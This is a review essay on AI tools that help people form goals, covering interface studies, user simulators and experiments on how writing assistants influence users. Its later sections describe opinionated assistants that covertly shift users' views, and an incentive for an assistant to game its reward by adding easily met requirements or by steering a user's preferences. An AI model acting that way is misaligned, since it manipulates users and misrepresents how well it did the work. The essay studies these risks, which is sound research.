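However, the user in these conversations follows a script and will move the search to Brooklyn regardless of what the assistant finds in New York. The test therefore measures whether an assistant can keep up with a changing goal, but not whether it can help someone form one.

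*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who does respond to what the assistant says, though the change is in the user's knowledge. (Lee also worked on DiscoverLLM.) The simulator divides a topic into concepts, some of which the user has to understand before others. A good explanation raises the user's knowledge of a concept by one level, on a scale from "unaware" to "knows well", unless the user lacks the background or has too much to take in at once. As in DiscoverLLM, progress is never reversed.

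Lee and colleagues checked KnowSim against 705 conversations with real people. Where people clearly did better with one assistant or rated it higher, the simulator favoured the same one 73–74% of the time. But on the measure that allowed a comparison with simpler simulators, KnowSim beat the best of them by only one comparison out of 22. DiscoverLLM's simulator would benefit from a similar test, though knowledge is easier to test than preferences because an exam has right answers.

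*Beyond expert users* (2026) comes closest to the essay writer's situation. It argues that assistants should help people form preferences as well as ask about them, and tests this with a simulated shopper who acquires preferences by learning about products. In one conversation, there is still a right dress for the assistant to find, but the shopper starts out knowing only that they want a simple A-line dress with no hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions, eight of them before looking at the catalogue. The shopper could answer only some of the 20, and the model asked about pockets more than once. When it eventually described some dresses in detail, the shopper acquired many new preferences, and the model found the right dress on the last turn.

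More recent models don't necessarily ask so many questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer for simulated people, who often leave out things they want. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of the relevant cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions asked about something the person had left out, while 53% asked about something the person had already said.

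The simulated people sometimes made up answers, too. When one agent asked four of them which year a request referred to, they all said 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, so the agent failed all four times, although it had succeeded with the original request without asking.

No published study appears to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on users with unformed goals like those in DiscoverLLM. The two models that Kim and colleagues trained are small, with eight billion parameters each, and even after training, the options they offered were often too similar to help. A much larger model might offer better options with only a good prompt, or it might write such polished first drafts that it offers alternatives even less often.

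## Interfaces that offer options, and the pull of the first one

Designers can build interfaces that show users several options to compare before they choose one, so seeing alternatives doesn't have to depend on the model's training.

### Criticising examples

Designers of online catalogues dealt with undecided users long before generative AI. A person looking for a flat might say only that it has to be cheap. In a method called *example critiquing*, the program shows a few cheap flats, the person criticises one ("too far from the station"), and the program uses the criticism to choose the next few. The person works out what they want by reacting to flats instead of filling in a form about every feature.

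The examples have to provoke useful criticisms. If every flat on the screen is on a busy road, the person may not realise that they care about noise. *Increasing user decision accuracy using suggestions* (Pu, Viappiani and Faltings, 2006) therefore describes a system that adds options that would become attractive if the person had a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a slightly more expensive flat on a quiet street. In user studies, these suggestions increased "decision accuracy" by up to 75%. A longer article, *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006), reported an improvement of up to 78% and found that suggestions led people to state more preferences.

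Decision accuracy is how often users find their "target option", the one they would like best in the whole collection. The researchers designed for people who discover their preferences along the way, but scored the design against a favourite that was already in the catalogue. That measure is reasonable for a fixed list of flats, but it can't be used for essays, because nobody can list every possible essay and check whether the writer found the best one.

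Chen and Pu (2006), in *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, compared two ways of collecting the criticisms. People made better decisions with less effort when they came up with their own criticisms than when they picked from ones the program proposed. Coming up with criticisms may be harder with essays. The features of a flat already have names, such as price and distance, but the essay writer couldn't say what was wrong with the formal draft.

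### When the system has to make the options

A writing or drawing tool has no catalogue to search, so it has to generate the examples. A user of StoryEnsemble, one of the systems in Ram and colleagues' review, types a brief starting point and gets several imagined people to design for. The system then generates a set of problems based on the people the user picks, and a set of solutions to the problems they choose.

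Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Instruments*, describe a similar process for images. Emma wants to illustrate a social media post about how serene she feels outdoors. She asks for a picture of a bird but doesn't quite like the style, so she drags the picture into a box on the screen, which fills with versions in other styles. She picks a simple drawing and drags it into a second box labelled "different types of bird", which produces other birds drawn the same way. She then places a frame around one of the birds, and the system paints a landscape around it. Emma never has to put the style into words. (Emma is invented, but 12 real people tried the tools and described their impressions.)

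Feeding each choice into the next round reduces the number of pictures a user has to look at. With three options for each of four details, there are 81 possible pictures (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), but a user who settles one detail per round sees only 12. But early choices limit later ones. Emma might have preferred a realistic style for an owl, but she won't find out because she gave up that style before any owl appeared.

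Other systems ask open-ended questions. CASEbot talks with someone with a vague question about their health and gradually turns the answers into an experiment they can run on themselves. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), the user proposes a product for university students, and one version of the assistant asks a thought-provoking question meant to lead to other ideas. It then lists the original idea and the alternatives and asks the user to choose the most "unique and creative" one to develop.

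A question like this might help the essay writer where "what tone do you want?" fails, because they can respond by coming up with new ideas and don't need to have an answer already. However, instructing users to choose the most creative idea also encourages them to value creativity, so someone who would have been happier with a plain, useful product may pick a stranger one.

### A list of requirements that the user can edit

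After a few rounds, a user's requirements are scattered over many messages. Kim, Son and colleagues (2025), in *IntentFlow*, built a writing tool that collects them in a list. (This is a different Kim from the lead author of DiscoverLLM.)

They first reviewed 46 papers on generative systems, selected from 2,381 search results, and identified four ways to help users communicate what they want. *Articulation* turns a vague wish into specific instructions, and *exploration* brings up wishes the user hadn't considered. *Management* keeps track of wishes as they change, and *synchronisation* shows how the output reflects them. The most common feature, found in 16 papers, let users point to the part of an output they wanted to change. Only five papers described a way for users to go back to earlier wishes to edit or reuse them, and no system offered all four kinds of help.

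If a user asks IntentFlow for a short article on photosynthesis, it lists the overall goal and requirements such as being concise and covering the key processes. It also adds sliders, buttons and tags for details such as length and tone. The user can rewrite or delete a requirement, or pin it so that it carries over to later drafts. Pointing at a requirement highlights the sentences that reflect it. The user can also return to an earlier draft, which restores its list of requirements.

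To test IntentFlow, Kim and colleagues had 12 people write two short pieces, spending 20 minutes on each. They used IntentFlow for one and an ordinary chat interface with the same language model for the other. One piece was a social media post explaining a scientific concept, and the other was an email applying for a job as a personal secretary. Afterwards, the participants went through their messages and labelled the purpose of each. The table gives the average number of actions per person.

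| Action | Chat | IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a requirement | 4.42 | 3.75 |
| Adjusting a requirement | 1.17 | 4.50 |
| Repeating a requirement the system had got wrong | 4.33 | 0.50 |
| Deleting a requirement | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Returning to an earlier draft | 3.42 | 0.92 |

All the differences except the first were statistically significant. Participants also found IntentFlow less frustrating and rated it higher on all 11 questions about communicating what they wanted.

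The drop in repeated requirements mainly reflects better communication, which helps people who have goals but haven't fully expressed them. There is less evidence that the list helped people form goals. Participants rated IntentFlow higher for discovering what they wanted, but they added about as many requirements with either interface. The rise in adjustments is hard to interpret because the researchers automatically counted changes to sliders and buttons as adjustments, and the chat interface had neither.

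### Tentative wishes and firm decisions

IntentFlow lets users pin the requirements they want to keep. Ram and colleagues found that almost no system distinguishes a tentative preference from a firm commitment.

The review began with 1,352 papers published between January 2016 and August 2026 at eleven human-computer interaction venues. The reviewers excluded 977 based on titles and abstracts and another 182 after reading them in full, then added five they already knew. Two researchers independently classified 50 of the resulting 198 papers, discussed their disagreements, and divided the rest.

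The table summarises how the systems dealt with each of the three reasons for a vague request.

| Goal, as the designer sees it | Typical response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underexpressed | Check or correct an interpretation | DiLogics asks the user to confirm an action on a web page when it is uncertain |
| Underconstrained | Fill in a default, or add a control for the open detail | Sonora adds a sound at a default volume and position, which the user can change |
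| Unformed | Offer candidates or ask exploratory questions | PersonaFlow simulates experts on a research topic, and the user keeps the useful ones |

The goals and responses match neatly partly because of the method Ram and colleagues used. They inferred what a designer assumed about users largely from what the system did, and they drew up a separate list of responses for each kind of goal. The table is therefore a useful guide to designers' assumptions, but it is not evidence that the responses work.

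For all three kinds of goal, systems tend to produce something first and ask users to react to it, even when the users could have said what they wanted.

Ram and colleagues base the difference between tentative and firm wishes on Bratman's philosophy, in which a desire is one consideration to weigh against others, while an intention settles what a person will do. The "overwhelming majority" of the systems don't distinguish between the two and act on whatever the user says. They give the essay writer's "maybe a unique tone?" the same weight as a firm limit of 800 words. If the two conflict, the system has no basis for giving up the tone rather than the limit.

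A system can be 99% sure that the user asked for an intimate tone even when the user is only trying it out, so better inference wouldn't solve this problem. Ram and colleagues suggest showing a preview when a wish is tentative and carrying it out when it is firm. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping experimental versions next to the settled one until the user adopts, merges or discards them. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes a diagram of a worker's goals, with solid outlines for goals the worker has endorsed and dotted outlines for those that are provisional or inferred by the system.

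### How a first example narrows later ideas

*Fixation* means staying close to the first option seen when others would serve better. In a 1991 experiment, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave some designers a problem with an example solution and others the problem alone. Both groups produced a similar number of designs, but the designs by those who had seen the example resembled it more.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an image generator helps people think of designs unlike an example they have been shown. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many different characters as they could for a kind, caring chatbot. The written brief included an example picture of a robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty participants worked without any tool, twenty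 could use Google image search, and twenty could use Midjourney, which generates images from text.

Raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of the robot's features appeared in each sketch. Converted to percentages, the estimates from the researchers' statistical model are about 24% of the features without a tool, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. Sketches made with Midjourney therefore copied about one and a half more features than those made without a tool, but only about a quarter of a feature more than those made with image search. This small difference hardly supports the claim in *FocusGen* (2026) that image generators cause more fixation than traditional sources of inspiration.

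The evidence on the other results was also weaker. The Midjourney group probably produced fewer and less varied sketches than the group without a tool, but image search reduced the number and variety more. The effect on originality was very small.

The prompts help explain the copying. Of 117 prompts, 44% contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 57% mentioned a robot or chatbot. Of the images Midjourney produced from these prompts, 44% were robots much like the one in the brief. Sketches also tended to share more features with the example when the images just before them did. This correlation doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, since someone already thinking about robots would both ask for robots and draw them.

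Some participants fixated on Midjourney's images instead of the robot. One typed "goddess", drew a woman's face, and then two more faces much like it. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this *fixation displacement*. Their main measure does not detect this because a woman's face has few features in common with the robot.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) theorizes that this happens because models tend to produce typical ideas, and reading them makes it harder for people to recall their own. This resembles query theory, in which, for example, thinking of a mug's good points makes its bad points harder to recall.

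Other research suggests that AI can loosen people's attachment to an idea. Participants in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) adjusted the settings of a design with an AI that suggested alternatives and gave reasons. One participant, who was trying to raise user ratings, assumed that more advertising would lower them, but learned from a suggestion that it did less harm than expected. The AI contradicted an idea this participant already had, whereas the chatbot designers often asked Midjourney for more of what they had just seen.

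An AI's suggestions can also broaden people's exploration while directing it. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) tested an image editor in which an AI turned possible interpretations of a request into controls that people could try immediately. Participants rated this version higher than the ordinary one for exploration and enjoyment, and none preferred the ordinary one for exploring. But the researchers warn that these ratings don't mean people explored more independently or thoroughly, because the AI's suggestions influenced where they looked.

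### Several drafts before any feedback

If the first option has such a pull, people might do better by producing several before improving any of them. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) tested this with novice designers making web advertisements, in *Parallel prototyping leads to better design results, more divergence, and increased self-efficacy*. One group received criticism after each draft, while the other created several drafts before receiving any.

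The second group's advertisements performed better online, as measured by clicks, and experts rated them more highly. Independent raters also found this group's drafts more diverse, and its members gained more confidence in their ability. A later study, *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, also found benefits from working on several prototypes at once. Its participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits, so users may not ask for several drafts even when doing so would help them.

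One likely reason is that comparing drafts shows people what could be different. A designer with only one draft tends to ask how to improve it, but having three also lets them ask which approach to take. Criticism may also be easier to accept when it isn't aimed at their only draft. But this method doesn't replace revision, since Dow and colleagues' second group also received criticism at several points and used it to improve their work.

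These designers made every draft themselves. Someone choosing between three generated advertisements compares them but skips the thinking that goes into making each one. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) suggests restoring some of that thinking by showing people several interpretations of their first prompt and having them say what each gets right and wrong before they refine anything.

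### Separating exploring from refining

Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, built HAICo, an image tool that has users compare ideas before they see any finished image. Suppose a user wants a poster encouraging students to spend less time on their phones. HAICo first shows a grid of idea cards, each with a title, a small picture and a short description. It prompts the model to look for connections in distant fields such as mythology, history and internet culture. One card proposed a poster based on the joke about an interrupting cow. The user can ask for more cards, edit one or write their own, and then turn a card into an image.

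To refine the image, the user describes a change, such as having the students in the background do something more fun. HAICo breaks the request into specific choices and offers several options for each. For this request, the options for the cow's role included a friendly mascot and a playful coach. The user can go back to the idea cards at any time without losing the image.

Wen and colleagues had 24 people make posters with HAICo and, separately, with ChatGPT, which used the same language and image models. Neither tool could generate several images at once. With HAICo, people explored an average of 2.9 ideas, compared with 2.0 with ChatGPT, and needed about half as many requests to refine each one. Five raters gave the HAICo posters 3.2 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.4 for the ChatGPT posters. Each person's HAICo posters also differed more from one another. The two tools did not differ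 significantly in how useful the posters were or how many each person made.

Thirteen participants said the idea cards helped them get started, and one explained that at first "you may not know what you really want". In about three quarters of refinements, people changed at least one of the options HAICo had selected as the best match for their request. One participant who asked for Mexican-style art chose Aztec, which they hadn't considered. These changes could mean that people were forming preferences as they read the options, or that HAICo had misinterpreted their requests.

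HAICo differs from ChatGPT in many ways, so the results support its combination of features but not any single one. Almost all the participants were computer scientists. Four of the five raters had also taken part in the study, though they didn't know which tool had produced each poster. A high novelty score doesn't mean a poster was closer to what its maker wanted. Two participants felt they were guiding and selecting the system's ideas rather than coming up with the main idea themselves.

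### When options get in the way

Students in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a study of beginners making music, valued the AI's many ideas but reported decision fatigue from choosing among them. The researchers suggest offering rough or ambiguous drafts that leave room for the user's own ideas. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues make a similar suggestion because earlier research found that people fixate less on unfinished examples. A rough sketch is also quicker to look over, but users can't judge details it leaves out, such as the wording of a joke.

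Another solution is to organise the options. *Mylar*, a tool by Chier, Almeda and Hartmann (2026) for designing online art portfolios, shows each version as a point on a map. Artists can label the two axes themselves, and earlier versions stay on the map, so they can try a new direction without abandoning an old one. As they compared versions, some of the 12 artists in the study sessions reconsidered how they wanted to present their work.

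Options that resemble one another take time to read but give people little to choose between. If all three drafts of an essay are warm, the writer's choice doesn't show whether they want warmth. Asking for variety isn't always enough. Wen and colleagues got more diverse ideas from the same model by telling it to connect distant fields than by telling it to be "creative and diverse". Even varied options can leave out the right one, so users need a way to reject them all or add their own, as HAICo's blank cards allow.

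Offering each person varied options also doesn't guarantee that different people will produce different work. *FocusGen* cites a study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. Each person may feel they have explored widely while the model leads many of them to the same few ideas.

People who already know what they want have to wait for options they don't need. In a technical test, HAICo took 14 seconds on average to produce the idea cards and 33.5 seconds to finish the cards' pictures, before it generated an actual image. Five of the 24 participants said ChatGPT was still useful when they had a clear idea.

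Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what share of users are undecided. Suppose looking through the options takes everyone one minute but saves undecided users five. The tool then saves time overall only if more than one user in five is undecided.

A tool could avoid the delay by offering options only to people who need them. Ram and colleagues suggest starting with varied candidates for an undecided user, moving to controls for specific details once the user has a direction, and confirming the request once the goal is settled. Most of the systems they reviewed use one approach throughout. It would be simpler to let users ask for options, but many won't. Wen and colleagues' participants could have asked ChatGPT for a list of ideas before requesting an image, yet they explored fewer ideas with it than with HAICo.

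## How much of the goal comes from the system

A traveller who reads an AI's itinerary and then asks for a rest stop has added a requirement, but the AI helped prompt it by leaving out breaks. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* presents CoTrace, a program that reads a conversation transcript and divides credit for each requirement between the user and the AI.

### Tracing requirements to their source

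CoTrace represents a goal as an outcome, such as a full-day itinerary for Manhattan, and a list of requirements that a reader could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". Language models carry out most of the analysis, which has four steps:

1. Split each message into small actions. Label each action as shaping the goal (proposing or constraining something), carrying it out (drafting, coding or searching), or neither.
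2. List the requirements and record who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. Search the conversation for actions that influenced each requirement. A direct connection, such as asking for the rest stop, scores 4 or 5. An indirect one, in which the action only helped to prompt the requirement, scores 1 to 3.
4. Add up each party's scores, keeping shaping separate from carrying out.

Suppose the AI's itinerary has six museums and no breaks, and the user then asks for a rest stop. The request scores 5, and the itinerary might score 2 for prompting it. But writing an itinerary counts as carrying out the goal rather than shaping it, so the user gets all the credit for shaping under the published formula. If the itinerary's 2 points counted as shaping, the AI's share would be 2/7, or 29%.

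The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 conversations that people had shared from five companies' chatbots, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and almost all of the work of carrying out the goals. They rarely set the overall aim and contributed more to specific details, such as technical constraints and checks for errors. They shaped technical tasks more than writing or planning, and in data analysis they eventually created more requirements than the users did.

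These percentages probably understate the models' influence. CoTrace counts drafts as carrying out the goal rather than shaping it, and it includes a requirement only if someone states it or treats it as binding. If an AI gives an essay a solemn tone and the user never mentions it, the tone doesn't count as a requirement.

One researcher classified 30 requirements that users had created under the AI's indirect influence. In 18 of them (60%), the user was responding to material from the AI. In 11 of those 18 (37% of all 30), the AI had delivered a piece of work that the user then wanted to refine. Most of the other seven came after the AI gave background information. Because the sample is small, the true share for delivered work could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%.

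### Chatbots and agents

The researchers also compared chatbots with AI agents, which can use tools and edit work on their own. Chatbots created 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 47% in data analysis and 38% in planning. Agents created 5%, 6% and 18%, respectively.

Agents don't necessarily leave more decisions to the user. If an agent chooses which neighbourhoods to include in an itinerary without saying so, CoTrace may find no stated requirement to credit to it. A simulation supports this explanation. When agents had to send a message before each action, their share of the requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. Without that rule, they mostly sent messages after acting, to report what they had done.

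Vague requests also leave more for the AI to decide. When the researchers encouraged simulated users to be vague, the share of requirements that came from the assistants rose from 31% to 70%. Real people with unformed goals may leave just as much to the AI, although they can reject what they get. In these simulations, conversations that produced more requirements didn't produce better work.

### How reliable the percentages are

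One researcher checked samples of CoTrace's output and judged 92–97% of the labels correct. But a label that looks reasonable can still be wrong. For example, the traveller may have planned to ask for a rest stop before seeing the itinerary, and this wouldn't appear in the transcript.

The language model that acts as judge can also make systematic mistakes. Six of the nine errors found in the influence labels credited the wrong party. In some, the judge credited the user with a requirement that the AI had worked out from the user's broad aim. When the researchers added random errors to as many as 30% of the labels, the AI's share of shaping changed by less than one percentage point. But a tendency to favour users would skew the result, because it would not cancel out as random errors largely do.

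The estimate also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-5.2, the main judge, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant, while a small Llama model traced 77% to it. Larger models agreed with GPT-5.2 more closely.

The conversations aren't a random sample of AI use, because people chose which chats to share and the researchers kept only those with sustained collaboration. Many used older models such as GPT-4o, and current models may take more or less initiative.

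Users don't have a firm idea of how much they contribute. In a separate study, ten people planned one trip with an AI and another with a human partner. They rated how much they and the AI had contributed, looked at CoTrace's analysis, and then rated both again on the same five-point scale. Their ratings of how much they had done to carry out the plan fell by 1.8 points.

People's views of who had shaped the goal changed less consistently. On average, they rated their own influence 0.2 points higher than before and the AI's 0.4 points lower. But individual ratings of the AI's influence moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points. People were therefore unsure how much the AI had shaped the plan, but they didn't consistently underestimate it.

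Nine of the ten participants said the analysis helped them notice something new. One agreed with the final plan but realised, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another complained that CoTrace "doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items". Participants may have adjusted their ratings towards the numbers on the screen, and nobody knew the true shares.

### Experiments with biased writing assistants

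To find out what an AI changed, researchers need to know what people would have written without it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest used an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had set the assistant to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

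People who used an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for its side in a given sentence. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used an assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, a small effect that would move an average person to about the 58th percentile of the group without an assistant.

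Some people probably accepted the assistant's suggestions so they could finish sooner, but this doesn't explain the whole effect. Only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant, and posts that took four to six minutes to write still leaned towards the assistant's position.

Few people noticed the bias. Among those who probably already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. Only about 20% of the second group thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

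*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several members of the 2023 team, ran with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who saw AI autocomplete suggestions shifted their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had less effect, so the new information alone doesn't explain the shift.

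Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. They may differ from the others because they chose to reject the text, but they probably tend to disagree with the assistant, which should make a shift towards its view harder to find.

The second experiment measured opinions weeks before people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its view, while those who wrote alone didn't. Most of those who used the assistant thought its suggestions were balanced and denied being influenced by them. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them afterwards, didn't reduce the effect. The experiments didn't test whether the new opinions lasted.

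### How a suggestion becomes part of the plan

To learn how this influence works, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. Each person watched a replay of their writing session and explained what they had been thinking. Many had paused to plan their next sentence when a suggestion appeared, and they began judging it instead of finishing their own thought. Judging a suggestion took less effort than coming up with a sentence, and people often accepted text just because they didn't disagree with it.

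One participant had planned to write "more on the positives" of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". This person may have believed all along that these problems were real, but had not planned to write about them. The assistant therefore changed the person's goal for the post without necessarily changing their beliefs.

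Participants still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. That freedom protects people from suggestions they dislike, but it protects them less from acceptable suggestions that replace something they would otherwise have written.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People were more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had suggested it, even when the analysis accounted for the text they had accepted. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with people writing alone, because the assistant continued whatever a person had already typed and might have suggested a topic the person was about to raise anyway.

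These studies all come from an overlapping group of researchers and used assistants designed to favour one side, which an ordinary assistant may do less consistently. The experiments also mainly measured opinions on public questions. Someone writing about their own father may have firmer views about what to say, though perhaps not about every paragraph.

### When a system can change the standard it must meet

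Training could produce a similar push without anyone intending it. If developers reward an assistant for satisfying a user's goal that it can also change, the assistant may score higher by making the goal easier to satisfy.

An assistant can raise the share of requirements met without improving the work, for example by adding easy ones. In CoTrace's simulations, the finished work met 75% of the requirements the assistants had created, but only 63% of those the users had created. The gap came almost entirely from requirements that the assistants met in the same turn they introduced them. Suppose an essay meets six of a user's ten requirements, and the assistant then adds five more that the essay already meets. The score rises from 60% to 73% (11 out of 15) without any improvement to the essay.

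An assistant could also change what the user wants. Suppose a writer wants a candid essay, but the assistant is better at writing comforting ones. To someone who wants candour, each of its candid drafts is worth 6 points and each comforting draft 2. To someone who wants comfort, a candid draft is worth 3 and a comforting draft 9. Suppose also that one polished comforting draft is enough to make the writer want comfort from then on.

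The assistant can write only candid drafts, which leave the writer's goal unchanged, or only comforting ones. The table shows how the total score for two or three drafts depends on which goal the developers use to judge them.

| Goal used to judge the drafts | Two candid | Two comforting | Three candid | Three comforting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's goal at the start | 12 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
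| The writer's goal when each draft arrives | 12 | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| The writer's goal at the end | 12 | 18 | 18 | 27 |

Candid drafts score higher when judged by the writer's initial goal, and comforting drafts score higher when judged by the final goal. If each draft is judged by the goal the writer has when it arrives, the better kind depends on the length of the conversation. The first comforting draft scores only 2, but it raises the score of every later one to 9, so comforting drafts have the higher total from the third draft onwards.

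We can't decide from the scores alone whether to judge the assistant by the writer's initial goal or final goal, because the scores would be the same in two different cases. The comforting draft may have made the writer realise that a candid essay would hurt their family, and judging by the initial goal would then penalise the assistant for helping. Or the draft may have won the writer over with flattery, and judging by the final goal would then reward manipulation.

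In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues developed a general model of this problem called the dynamic reward Markov decision process. Kanwal and Tran explain that, unlike an assistance game, this model treats what a person values as part of the changing situation, so the system's actions can alter it.

Carroll and colleagues showed that existing training methods favour what people want at particular moments. Learning from demonstrations favours what they wanted early on, reinforcement learning from human feedback favours their judgements after an interaction, and recommendation systems that maximise engagement favour their immediate wants.

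Kanwal and Tran also considered a cautious rule that permits a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might hold. Suppose the writer's unaided essay would be worth 5 to someone who wants candour and 4 to someone who wants comfort. The assistant's candid draft is worth 6 and 3 by those standards, and its comforting draft is worth 2 and 9. Each draft is worse than the unaided essay by one standard, so the rule does not let the assistant help. They expect that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations.

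CollabLLM and DiscoverLLM were trained with simulated users whose goals were fixed, so those assistants couldn't gain anything by changing a user's goal. Training on satisfaction ratings from real people could reward an assistant for doing so. The example describes an incentive but isn't evidence that any current writing assistant has learned to exploit it.

### Putting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose an approach called Constructive Alignment, in which developers measure how AI systems change people's preferences and limit that change. Their model includes the person's beliefs and preferences, and separates the system's actions from the interface that presents them. A designer could then ask whether a writer came to want comfort because of what a draft said or because the interface always displayed that draft first.

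The system tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints. It should avoid creating conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values, and the person should approve of the process when looking back. It should limit how far it changes their preferences, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

The limit on changing preferences compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have under some baseline:

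influence at time t = distance between expected preferences with the system and with the baseline

The distance between a user's goal with the system and what it would have been without it must stay below one limit at any one time, and the total over time must stay below another. Suppose a writer's wish for candour starts at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Working alone, the writer would be at 7 after the first draft and 6 after the second. With the assistant, they would be at 5 and then 3. The distances are 2 and 3, for a total of 5. If the limits were 2.5 at any one time and 4 in total, the assistant would break both.

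The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the same writer would have reached 5 and then 4 with a good human editor, the distances from that baseline are 0 and 1, and the assistant passes easily. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system, for example.

The formula can also miss large changes because it compares averages. If an assistant is equally likely to raise a writer's rating from 7 to 10 or lower it to 4, the expected rating is still 7. This equals the baseline of 7, so the measured influence is zero even though the writer's rating is certain to change.

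Developers would also have to estimate preferences they can't observe directly. Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch and don't specify the limits, the baseline or the measure of distance. They haven't tested the model on users.

### When influence is acceptable

Ruling out all influence would also rule out good advice. One possible test is whether people endorse the change in their goals on reflection. Under this test, the person affected decides whether the influence was acceptable, so the writer who is grateful to have noticed the risk to their family could decide that it was.

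But successful manipulation can also make people approve of the result. The writer who now wants comfort will judge the essay by how comforting it is and be satisfied. The test would be harder to pass by manipulation if we asked again a week later, after the writer had seen good candid drafts and learned how the assistant chose what to show. We still wouldn't know whether the writer's new standard is better than the old one.

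Another proposal is to disclose who suggested what. According to Ram and colleagues, systems seldom keep this information once a user and an AI have shaped a goal together. One exception, CoExploreDS, marks whether the user or the AI wrote each part of a design problem or solution. Ram and colleagues warn that without such a record, people may come to believe the system's suggestions were their own ideas. This is plausible given the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended choices they hadn't made.

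The main evidence against relying on disclosure is that the warnings failed. People knew the assistant was biased and still moved towards its view. But those warnings were general. A label such as "the assistant suggested this" next to a particular requirement might work better, though it might also put people off goals that suit them. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* cites a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated ones, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better worded.

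Designers could instead offer several options so that users can compare a suggestion with alternatives before adopting it, which should make them less likely to fixate on a single draft. But whoever selects the options still influences the user's goal. Ram and colleagues argue that when users form a goal by choosing among candidates, a different set would have produced a different goal. For example, an assistant could offer one polished, comforting draft and two clumsy, candid ones, and the user's choice would still look free. Letting users add their own option helps only if they can think of what is missing.

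Kanwal and Tran argue that no interaction design is neutral, because each makes some actions easier than others. Even an empty text box favours people who can already describe what they want. On this view, designers can't avoid responsibility by claiming they only respond to users' preferences, and must decide which kinds of influence to allow.

This view risks making all influence seem equally acceptable. Showing two drafts in random order and hiding one are both design choices, but hiding a draft removes an option. Some displays are also neutral for some people. The newsletter writer will pick the jokey draft wherever it appears, while the essay writer may pick whichever comes first. Designers can therefore test a display by varying it across users and checking whose goals change.
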